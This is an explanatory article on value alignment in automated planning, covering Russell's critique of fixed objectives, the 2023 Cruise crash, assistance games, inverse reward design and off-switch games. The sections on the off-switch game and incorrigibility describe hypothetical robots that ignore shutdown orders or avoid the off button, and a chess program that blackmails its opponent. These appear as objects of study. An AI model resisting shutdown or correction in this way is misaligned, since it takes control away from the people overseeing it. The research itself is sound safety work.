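# Value alignment for autonomous planning systems: checking goals and plans against human values

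## Planning systems and Russell's value-alignment problem

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to work out in advance what to do. Such a program, called a planning system or planner, takes an objective and a description of the situation, and returns a sequence of actions. Planners find routes for satellite navigation, schedule freight, order the steps of robot assembly and choose the movements of self-driving cars. Value alignment is agreement between the objective a machine pursues and what the people it affects want or value. It matters for planners because a planner works only on the objective in its input. If that objective leaves out something people care about, the planner can run correctly and still return a plan that nobody would have accepted.

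### What a planner takes in and gives out

A classical planner describes the world using facts, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment. For a delivery van and one parcel, the facts might include "the van is at the depot", "the parcel is on the depot floor" and "the parcel is in the van". A state is a full list of which facts hold. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Loading requires the van and the parcel to be at the depot, and its effect is that the parcel is in the van. Driving changes where the van is. Unloading requires the van to be at the house with the parcel inside, and leaves the parcel on the doorstep.

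The goal is the set of facts that must hold at the end, here only "the parcel is on the doorstep". Anyone can check the plan "load, drive, unload" by hand by starting from the initial state, confirming each action's preconditions and applying its effects in turn, and then seeing whether the goal holds. Every action has a cost, in minutes, fuel or money, and if several plans pass, the planner returns the one with the lowest total. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whose work is the starting point for much of the current discussion of value alignment, describes planning in the same terms in *If We Succeed* (2022). The planner takes a cost function and a goal criterion and returns the lowest-cost action sequence that leads to a goal state. If no fact records that the parcel is fragile, the planner rates throwing it at the door as highly as setting it down, and higher if throwing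 saves ten seconds.

All this assumes that each action has one certain result. Roads do not work that way, since a car that signals to change lanes may or may not find that the driver behind makes room. A Markov decision process, or MDP, allows for this. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and rewards. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step from state s to state s′ by way of action a. Because nobody can know beforehand which states will come up, the solution is a policy, a rule that names an action for every state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

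R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gives backgammon as an example. The reward is zero at every step until the game ends, and then some number between −192 and +192 that depends on who won and how. That short rule defines the whole task, and it leaves nothing out, because within the game there is nothing else to want.

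### A fixed objective and what it omits

Russell calls this way of building machines the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it. In *Human Compatible*, he traces the same pattern in control theory, economics, operations research and statistics. He argues that the model suits artificial tasks, such as chess and shortest-path problems, where the objective is built in, but misleads everywhere else, including in driving, which has no built-in objective.

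Russell and Norvig (2021) illustrate the problem with a self-driving car in section 1.1.5 of *Artificial Intelligence* (fourth edition). The car's objective cannot simply be to reach the destination safely, because any drive carries some risk of injury from other drivers or failing equipment, and "a strict goal of safety requires staying in the garage". Somebody has to trade progress against risk. Other trade-offs are just as hard to settle beforehand, such as how much the car may annoy other drivers and how gently it should brake to spare its passenger. They call the task of making a machine's objective agree with people's true preferences the value alignment problem.

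An objective can also fail in the other direction. Suppose a car can take route A, which takes 10 minutes and passes one cyclist closely, or route B, which takes 14 minutes with no close pass. A planner told only to save time returns route A, which is correct by its objective. The obvious fix is to add a penalty of w minutes for each close pass. Route A then totals 10 + w and route B totals 14, so the planner switches to B when w is greater than 4. No map or traffic feed contains w, so a person has to supply it. If the designers count only danger, the plan with the lowest total is again to leave the car in the garage.

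By 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had seen a checkers program learn to beat its author, Arthur Samuel. In a passage that Russell quotes, Wiener warned that if people use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better make certain that the purpose they give it is "the purpose which we really desire". *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a machine trained on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country actually wants, the machine may win under those rules even though the country is lost. The article also describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Russell's usual illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then touched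 his food, his drink and his family.

Wiener's condition about interference matters as much as his point about purpose. A poorly worded objective is less dangerous when a person can watch a slow machine and stop it. Wiener thought speed removes this safeguard, because the operator may learn too late that the machine needed stopping. Russell and Norvig make a related point about laboratories, where researchers can reset a system, correct the objective and try again. On a public road, the first failure affects someone before researchers can correct the objective.

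A better planner can make matters worse. Suppose the car in the example gets a more detailed map, which includes a route C that takes 9 minutes and passes three cyclists closely. The planner now returns C, which saves one minute but adds two close passes, and it would do the same to save one second. Adding routes can never worsen the best available time, because the old routes remain available, but it can worsen whatever the objective leaves out. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) makes the general claim that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, optimising it will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those variables may be something people care about.

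The word "often" matters in that claim. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, grants that the claim is probably right when the objective drives its own variables to values that would not normally occur. The claim is less obvious when those variables only have to take plausible values. The same distinction applies to driving. Routes A and B both satisfy "arrive within 15 minutes", so that goal pushes the planner neither towards the cyclist nor away, whereas "arrive as early as possible" does push it towards the cyclist.

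Some AI researchers have replied to Russell that more intelligent machines will have better goals, as more intelligent people supposedly do. Russell sees very little evidence that this is true of people, and he does not think it would support the claim about machines. Also, the objective is an input in the standard model, so a better search procedure finds better ways to satisfy the objective without changing it.

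Russell accepts the standard model, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective, where people can completely and correctly state the objectives relevant to the machine's scope of action. The safety of a fixed objective therefore depends heavily on how wide that scope is. A program that only plans moves on a chessboard is safe with "win" as its whole objective, but Russell and Norvig point out that a program able to act beyond the board could raise its chances of winning by blackmailing its opponent. As a remedy, Russell proposes building machines that treat the stated objective as evidence of what people want and remain unsure of the rest.

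### Three questions about a plan

Complaints that a planner "did the wrong thing" can run together three separate questions:

1. Does the plan reach the goal?
2. Does the goal say what people want?
3. Does the plan respect values that the goal never mentions?

Whether a plan reaches its goal is a technical question that programs can answer. Russell notes that special-purpose reasoning systems already construct large, provably correct plans in logistics, construction and manufacturing. These plans are proven correct given a model, which consists of the listed facts and the stated effects of each action, but the proof does not establish that the model matches the real world.

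One can check a goal's wording against what people want before any planning starts. *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (2018) quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. Taken literally, this would mean driving at 125 miles an hour. Real cases tend to be less dramatic. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh recalls often getting stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled in the street. Its programmers had told it to avoid contact with moving objects, and it was avoiding something like a plastic bag in the wind. The programmers presumably wanted the car to avoid harm and used "avoid moving objects" as an approximation.

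A goal can also be good but incomplete. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that an agent with the right goal may still take the most efficient path to it and ignore the side effects. Route A is an example. The passenger did want to arrive soon, but the problem is the route's effect on a cyclist, whom the request doesn't mention.

The second and third questions would in principle be one if we had a complete statement of what people want, since it would mention the cyclist. Nobody has such a statement, and Russell and Norvig argue that nobody can anticipate every way in which a machine with a fixed objective might misbehave. The two questions also call for different work. One requires comparing a goal with people's wishes, and the other requires examining what a particular plan does along the way. Definitions of the problem also differ in whether they cover the plan. The textbook's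 definition concerns only the objective, while *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) asks that both the goals and the activities of autonomous systems stay in line with human values.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned a root-cause analysis from the engineering firm Exponent and filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). According to Exponent, the taxi struck the woman at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and braked to a halt in under two seconds. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour, dragging her underneath.

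That second movement was a designed response. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated its severity, partly from what the car had hit and which part of the car was struck, and selected a stopping manoeuvre to match. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software recorded a side impact, which led to the milder response of pulling over to the outermost lane and stopping there, away from traffic. Engineers call the intended end state of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent safety analysis based on the published reports, Koopman (2024) cautions that the term means only a stable stop and that the risk need not be minimal.

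The software first misjudged the woman's position, placing her at the side of the car when she was in front of it, because just before the impact the car's lidar (laser sensors) had only her raised leg in view. The taxi had already stopped in the outermost lane, where its next manoeuvre was meant to take it, but the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the spot. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The dragging ended because of a mismatch in wheel rotation, which the software treated as a vehicle malfunction. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

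The pullover bears on the third question, whether a plan respects values missing from its goal, because the goal "stopped in the outermost lane" includes nothing about a person under the car. Cruise's designers had accounted for people in the car's path. The car had an emergency stop for severe collisions, but the fact that should have triggered it was missing from the state. A check of the pullover against human values would probably have approved it if the check relied on the software's description of the scene.

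Koopman puts more of the blame on the design. The car had been tracking a pedestrian, had probably hit her and had then lost track of her, so Koopman thinks it should at least have needed an override from the remote staff before moving again. It moved after about a twentieth of a second, and the operators connected when the manoeuvre was already under way. Wiener had warned about machines that people cannot interfere with in time, and this happened here at less than 8 miles an hour. How sure a car should be that nobody is beneath it before it drives on is a value judgement. Better sensors would make the doubt rarer, but someone would still have to decide what the car should do when it arises.

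The third question had come up a few seconds earlier, without any perceptual error. Before the Nissan hit her, the woman had walked across the taxi's lane. The software accurately tracked her and correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the taxi arrived. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in the lane, the taxi sped up by 8 miles an hour. California's vehicle code requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or otherwise safeguard her, and Koopman considers the acceleration a potential violation.

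## Treating the stated objective as evidence of what people want

Russell's remedy, a machine that treats its stated objective only as evidence, rests on three principles from *Human Compatible*. Russell restates them in a shorter paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
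3. What people do is the ultimate source of information about their preferences.

Giving an order, taking the wheel and writing a reward function all count as things people do.

Uncertainty about the objective makes no difference if the planner can never learn more about it. The planner may as well average the possible objectives and optimise the average, which is the standard model again. Russell argues that averaging fails when more evidence can arrive. In the earlier choice between route A, at 10 + w minutes, and route B, at 14, suppose the penalty w for passing a cyclist closely is equally likely to be 2 or 10. On average w is 6, so A totals 16 and the planner takes B at 14. If it can first ask somebody who knows w, it takes A at 12 when w is 2 and B at 14 when w is 10, which averages 13. Asking therefore lowers the average total by one minute, so the planner should ask if doing so takes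 less than that.

### Assistance games

Three years before the book appeared, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form, now usually called an assistance game, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions, assumes the actions are roughly optimal and works out which reward function would explain them. This method has two flaws as a way to achieve value alignment. A robot that adopted the reward function of a person making coffee would try to get coffee for itself. And a person who just makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches teaches it less than one who explains the steps and points out where the spare coffee is.

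An assistance game is a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state s, act, and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions. The parameter θ stands for whatever determines what the human wants, such as the penalty w. Only the human knows θ, so the robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as the human acts. Because they share a reward, both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns, so designers don't have to program either behavior as a separate aim.

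In the paper's example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. A human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that read this as a clear preference for staples would make 90 of them, worth 45.9, although 50 of each would be worth 50. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, so the human gives up 0.02 on the first step and gains 4.1 on the second. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

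Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with a single decision-maker and a partly hidden state. The hidden part is θ, and the robot needs to remember only its current probabilities over θ. POMDPs are still hard to solve. The proof also assumes that the human and robot can agree on their strategies beforehand, which they concede is infeasible in reality. The basic game includes only one human, so it doesn't cover cases such as a passenger and a cyclist with conflicting interests. Russell counts acting for several people at once among the open problems.

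### Inverse reward design

Often a planner has a written reward function and nobody to observe. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same reasoning to the act of writing one. A designer picks a reward function because it makes the robot behave well in the situations the designer has in mind. The choice is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations and poor evidence about any others. The method has four steps:

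1. Describe every trajectory by its features, such as minutes taken and number of close passes, so that a reward function is a list of weights on features. Call the written weights θ̃ (the "proxy") and the unknown intended weights θ.
2. Work out how a robot optimising θ̃ would behave in the training environment M̃, meaning the situations the designer had in mind. Record the average features of that behaviour as φ̃.
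3. Score each candidate θ by how good that behaviour would be if θ were what the designer intended.
4. In a new environment, plan cautiously across the candidates that remain probable.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(θ | θ̃, M̃) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β θ·φ̃) / Z(θ)

P(θ) is the prior probability of θ, before the robot sees the proxy. The product θ·φ̃ is the value of the proxy's behaviour according to θ, and β sets how good the robot assumes the designer is. Z(θ) sums the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written. Without it, the robot would favour weights that rate every behaviour highly. Computing Z(θ) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so the researchers approximate it.

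Suppose the designer of the car considered only roads without cyclists. No training trajectory then includes a close pass, so the weight on close passes is always multiplied by zero. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the formula leaves its probabilities unchanged. In this case, the proxy's omission of close passes is no evidence that they are harmless.

The researchers draw a sample of candidates and choose the trajectory whose worst score across the sample is highest, because averaging over the candidates would discard this uncertainty. If the sampled penalties for a close pass are 0, 1 and 8 minutes, the average is 3, and a planner that averages takes route A, with a total of 13, over route B, with 14. The cautious planner uses A's worst total, 18, and takes B. Worst cases depend on where each scale has its zero, so the planner also needs a reference point. With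 the starting state as the reference, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. In a preliminary comparison, using the average features from training as the reference worked best.

The main experiment took place in Lavaland, a simulated grid on which a robot must reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps added 5% lava, which the designer had not thought of. In the simple version, the robot had a feature marking lava. In a harder version, it had only 50 raw numbers for each cell, and a simulated designer fitted the reward function to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The researchers counted the runs that touched lava. Robots that took the designer's reward function literally often drove into it, while inverse reward design with cautious planning mostly kept robots out, even without a lava feature. It also helped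 when two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors identified as one.

All methods did worse when the designer trained a classifier to label cells and then attached rewards to the labels, because the classifier could label lava as target. Uncertainty about the reward helps little if the system's description of the scene is wrong, as it was in the Cruise taxi.

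Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would steer round an unexpected pot of gold. They expect the probabilities to be more useful for asking the designer follow-up questions. The method also needs features whose weighted sum can come close to what the designer wants. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, there might be no such sum. The model of the designer's mistakes is simple, and designers can also misjudge what the machine can do.

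### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot's decision about whether to ask a human as a single move. The robot has one possible action, whose value to the human, U, it does not know. It can act immediately without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human, who knows U, to allow it or switch the robot off.

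Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A human with perfect judgement allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot should therefore leave its off switch alone even though the action is probably good. The paper proves more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

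Now let the human err with probability e, in either direction. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

which beats acting only when e is below 1/3. With a human who tosses a coin, deferring is worth 2. The paper's own illustration is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

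The threshold depends on the robot's confidence. If the action is good with probability 0.98, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.8, so acting becomes the better choice once the judge's error rate reaches about 4%. Designers cannot avoid this by keeping the robot artificially unsure. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and encouraging it to wait reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

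Asking must also carry no penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the main results depend on this. If asking carries a penalty c, which on the road is usually lost time, deferring is worth 8 − 12e − c. With an error rate e of 10%, a penalty of 2.8 cancels the benefit of deferring.

### When the robot's model is wrong

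The robot in this example has the right probabilities, but Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when a programming error makes them wrong. In one of Carey's games, a risky action is worth either +2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The human knows which case holds. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and computes +54 where the true value is −50. This robot is still uncertain about θ, but its reward function ranks the risky action best for every θ, so no order from the human can change its choice. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it calculates that shutting down would forfeit a large reward. A faulty robot faces a harmful action in 5% of games, which reduces the human's average payoff across all games by 2.5, more than the human can gain from all the other games together.

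If engineers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can again benefit, with an average of 0.9. That protection disappears if the robot can take a path on which the human can never press the button. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove or avoid it, and thinks this is feasible within assistance games. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a stronger negative result. Across a class of problems that includes a shutdown action and a way to tamper with the reward, no single reward function can meet all five of the usual criteria for a machine that accepts correction. The paper instead proposes separate safety rewards that take absolute priority over the task.

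Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a milder error, in which the robot's list of features does not match what the human cares about. In their simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often, and sometimes served their owners worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Designers should therefore err towards including too many features.

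They also propose a test for missing features. A robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood (choosing the θ that makes the human's orders most probable) should almost always agree with the first order it receives. The designer can have it obey for, say, ten rounds while it records how often its model, given only that round's order, would have picked the same action. If agreement is clearly below 100%, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. Carey replies that a flawed model can pass this test. A robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one will record perfect agreement and may then choose the bad one forever.

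Deference also fades when the robot's model of a person's preferences is right. Milli and colleagues proved that, as the robot learns, it ends up following orders only when they are the best available. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether deference should depend on the robot's uncertainty. One argument in favour is that a self-driving car should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. But a robot that is confident in a bad model also stops deferring, and an observer cannot tell it from a robot that is confident in a good one. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but recommend erring on the side of obedience until the models are better. Even a robot that knew a person's preferences exactly could need correcting, because the person may know some fact about the world that the robot lacks.

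### Private information

In the original off-switch game, the human knows every relevant fact. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption. In their example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code was written for 1.0 (legacy code) or 2.0 (modern code). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

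| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If instead the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the pair earns (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational human, even though its objective contains no error.

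The obvious remedies can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions, the optimal assistant asks less when the human is given more detail about the computer. Letting the assistant send a few messages can have the same effect. If it can report everything it observes, there is always an optimal policy in which it defers every time. In the file example, a human who knew both the version and the code type would approve only the two matching combinations, for an average value of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The picture a car sends to a remote operator therefore matters as much as the question it asks.

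### Solving larger games

For years the main practical objection to assistance games was that large ones were too hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational, but its experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a human and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and only the human sees the blueprint. Each correct block earns +1 and each wrong one −1.

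A standard learning algorithm ended up building almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, then searches over possible moves using those predictions to choose an action. With a simulated human, it built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed others like them.

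The result depends on a good model of the human, which the team based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Models that assumed people simply maximise reward were poor at predicting what people did. The blueprint also contains everything that counts in this game, so the experiment tests how well an assistant infers a hidden goal, not whether it would notice that a goal was incomplete. Laidlaw and colleagues propose the same approach for training language models but have not yet tried it.

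In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show how ordinary inverse learning can leave a robot pursuing the wrong goal. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. If the human wants an L, the next block can go on top or at the side, and the robot assumes either is equally likely. If the human wants the other shape, the block must go at the side. When the human places it there, a robot that gave the other shape probability b now gives it b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b). If b was below 1/3, the result is below 1/2 and the robot finishes the L. The human has no move that prevents this. The robot can avoid the mistake by assuming that people choose actions partly to be understood. Someone who wanted the L would then have built upwards, so a block at the side means the other shape. For a certain class of games, one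 round of this reasoning gives the exact optimum. They tested it on a simple block-building task.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient learning algorithms with a performance guarantee for assistance games that repeat many times while preferences change. Efficiency matters because even ten possible preferences and ten actions on each side produce 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. Over many rounds, their algorithms earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm too, and the assistant to see the reward after every round. Passengers in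 a self-driving car do not follow such an algorithm, and they seldom score each decision the car makes.

### Using the uncertainty as a check

A designer can turn these methods into a check that runs before the planner acts. The planner samples reward functions from its current probabilities, finds the best plan under each and compares the plans. For routes A and B, the best plans differ if some samples put the penalty for a close pass below 4 minutes and others put it above. The planner then has a reason to ask, or to take the cautious route if nobody can answer in time. If every sample gives the same plan, there is no point in asking because no answer could change the choice.

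The samples can agree even when the planner is misaligned. Carey's faulty robot would pass this check every time, because its reward function favours the risky action for every value of θ. The check relies on the same designer-supplied features, prior and model of human behaviour as the plan, so an error in any of these affects both. Certifying a planner requires evidence from outside it, such as a comparison of its choices with people's own answers.

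## Finding what a stated goal leaves out

What people say and do is reliable evidence of what they want only if they know roughly what the machine can do. Someone who thinks a delivery robot always takes the lift has no reason to tell it to keep off the stairs. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) argue that people's mistaken beliefs about the machine are a main cause of misalignment, and that research on reward functions has overlooked this cause. They study the problem in classical planning.

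### When a goal is misspecified

In one example, someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The stated goal is only that the tea is ready. The plan that takes the least effort uses the nearest leaves, which are poor-quality ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The person wanted good leaves, but either forgot to say so or never thought of the poor ones.

Write Gᴴ for the stated goal and G* for the true one. Let T(π, I, D) be the state that results from carrying out plan π from starting state I, where D is a model of the available actions. The stated goal is misspecified for a robot with starting state Iᴿ and model Dᴿ if there is some plan π for which

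T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊇ Gᴴ but T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊉ G*

A stated goal is misspecified if at least one plan reaches it but misses the true goal, even if the planner would never return that plan. For a passenger who minds close passes, "arrive within 15 minutes" is misspecified because route A satisfies it despite its close passes, although a planner might return route B.

Whether a goal is adequate also depends on the robot and its surroundings. In a kitchen with only good tea leaves, "the tea is ready" would be an adequate goal, but it would stop being adequate when somebody bought a box of cheap tea. Designers who give a planner new actions or a more detailed map therefore need to recheck its old goals.

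### Using the person's own plan

People leave facts out of a goal because of what they believe about the task, as well as because they forget. They don't ask for tea made with water because they don't imagine making it any other way, so asking "are you sure tea is all you need?" would not help much. They can still say whether they would mind if a robot made tea without water, but a kitchen has too many facts to ask about each one.

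Mechergui and Sreedharan narrow the list by using a plan that the person suggests. Here the plan is to fetch a ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot cannot climb ladders, which the person does not know. The plan is useless as instructions, but it still carries information about the result the person had in mind. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Check that the robot can reach the stated goal at all, and stop if it cannot.
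2. Simulate the person's plan in the person's model of the robot. Call the resulting state S. The true goal is assumed to lie within S, so S is an upper bound on it.
3. Look for a robot plan that achieves every fact in S. Such a plan must achieve the true goal, so the robot can use it without asking anything.
4. If there is no such plan, ask about the facts in S one at a time, in order of estimated value.

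The robot stops asking under any of three conditions:

- The person says yes to a fact that the robot cannot achieve.
- The robot cannot achieve all the facts with a yes together with the stated goal.
- The robot finds a plan that achieves the stated goal, every fact with a yes and every fact it has not yet asked about.

The first two conditions mean that no acceptable plan exists, while the third gives the robot a plan to carry out. In the tea example, the obstacle is that the robot used the ladder. Once the person says this doesn't matter, the robot can fetch the good leaves its own way. Over ten runs, it asked 4.2 questions on average and 8 at most.

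To order the questions, the robot estimates the probability that each fact f belongs to the true goal:

p(f ∈ G*) ∝ exp(−β |C(πᴴ) − C(π_f)|)

C counts the actions in a plan, πᴴ is the person's plan, and π_f is the shortest plan in the person's model for the stated goal plus f. The parameter β sets how strongly the robot expects people to choose efficient plans. If the person's plan is longer than the stated goal requires, a fact that would account for the extra steps is probably one they want.

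Suppose the person believes that tea from the nearest leaves takes two actions, while the suggested plan takes five. Adding "made with good leaves" to the goal makes the shortest plan five actions long, so this fact has a weight of 1. Adding "the ladder is by the cupboard" makes it four, which gives a weight of e⁻¹, or 0.37, when β is 1. Adding "made with water" leaves it at two, which gives a weight of e⁻³, or 0.05. "The robot used the ladder" also gets a weight of 1, because the formula does not distinguish a means from an end.

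These errors affect only the order and number of questions, since the robot drops a fact only after the person says no to it. They can still lead to wasted work if, for example, the person never rules out "the ladder is by the cupboard" and the robot puts a ladder there that it will not climb.

The value of a question combines this probability with how much each answer would help settle whether the true goal is achievable. If the answer is yes to something the robot cannot do, the true goal is not achievable. Calculating exact values would mean testing every subset of the facts, so Mechergui and Sreedharan use a lower bound that treats the facts as independent.

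Even in this simple setting, the problem is at least PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is among the hardest problems in that class. The proof turns any such problem into a goal-alignment problem:

- The robot gets the original problem, and the original goal becomes the true goal.
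- The person's model contains an imaginary action that has no preconditions and achieves the whole goal.
- The person suggests that action as the plan, and the robot may ask about every fact.

The robot can then satisfy the person if and only if the original problem has a plan. Letting the robot ask unlimited questions doesn't remove the difficulty, because even when it knows what the person wants, it must still work out whether it can provide it.

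### Tests with simulated people

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 planning-competition problems, five from each of five domains, with ten runs per problem. They created the stated goal by deleting one fact at random from each original goal, and the person's model by deleting some actions' preconditions and some of the facts that actions make false.

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could achieve everything in S, so it asked no questions. It saved far fewer questions in Blocksworld, a domain about stacking blocks, where it asked an average of 6.4 out of 7 possible questions on one problem. On one problem about planetary rovers, it asked an average of 29.3 out of 55. Across the 12 problems that needed questions, these averages total 121 out of a possible 192, or 63%. Much of the benefit therefore came from step 3, which doesn't estimate what the person wants.

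In the tests, a program that knew the true goal answered every question in place of a person, always correctly. The robot was also given the person's model, which a real robot would have to learn. If real people answered 5% of questions wrongly, the chance of at least one error would be about 26% over six questions and 77% over 29. A mistaken "no" permanently removes a fact the person wanted, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

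In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) cite evidence that people who write step-by-step instructions for robots tend to include too much detail. Needless steps make the plan longer, and the extra length counts as evidence of unstated wishes under the probability formula. Their interface, Distill, instead removes steps that later ones imply, lets the person restore any that matter, and then asks whether they care about each remaining action or only its result.

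In one of Li and Porfirio's examples, a nurse tells a robot to fetch medication, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the corridor, it should hand over the medication there, but a robot that follows the instructions literally goes to the room first. Li and Porfirio report that Distill helped people refine their initial instructions in a crowdsourced study. In the tea example, "only the result" would be enough to dispose of the ladder.

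Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tried using language models for goal alignment on 500 benchmark problems. Each model received the person's plan, the person's and robot's versions of the problem, and the robot's incomplete goal, and had to name the full goal. None of the four models asked a question unprompted, though this is weak evidence because the prompts requested an answer.

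Prompting the models to ask questions first had mixed effects. Gemma-4-26B's share of fully correct answers in Blocksworld rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen3.5-27B's share in the Rovers domain fell from 52% to 37%. Qwen also added unwanted facts to 36% of its answers on average, up from 11%. Another language model played the person answering the questions, and it sometimes listed the whole goal, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes gave false information. All the models tested were fairly small and had downloadable weights, so the results may not carry over to the strongest systems.

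### Does the true goal lie within what the person expected?

Goal alignment depends on the true goal lying within S, the end state the person's plan would produce in their own model. If the person wants something outside S, the robot never asks about it, and even a plan that achieves all of S can disappoint them.

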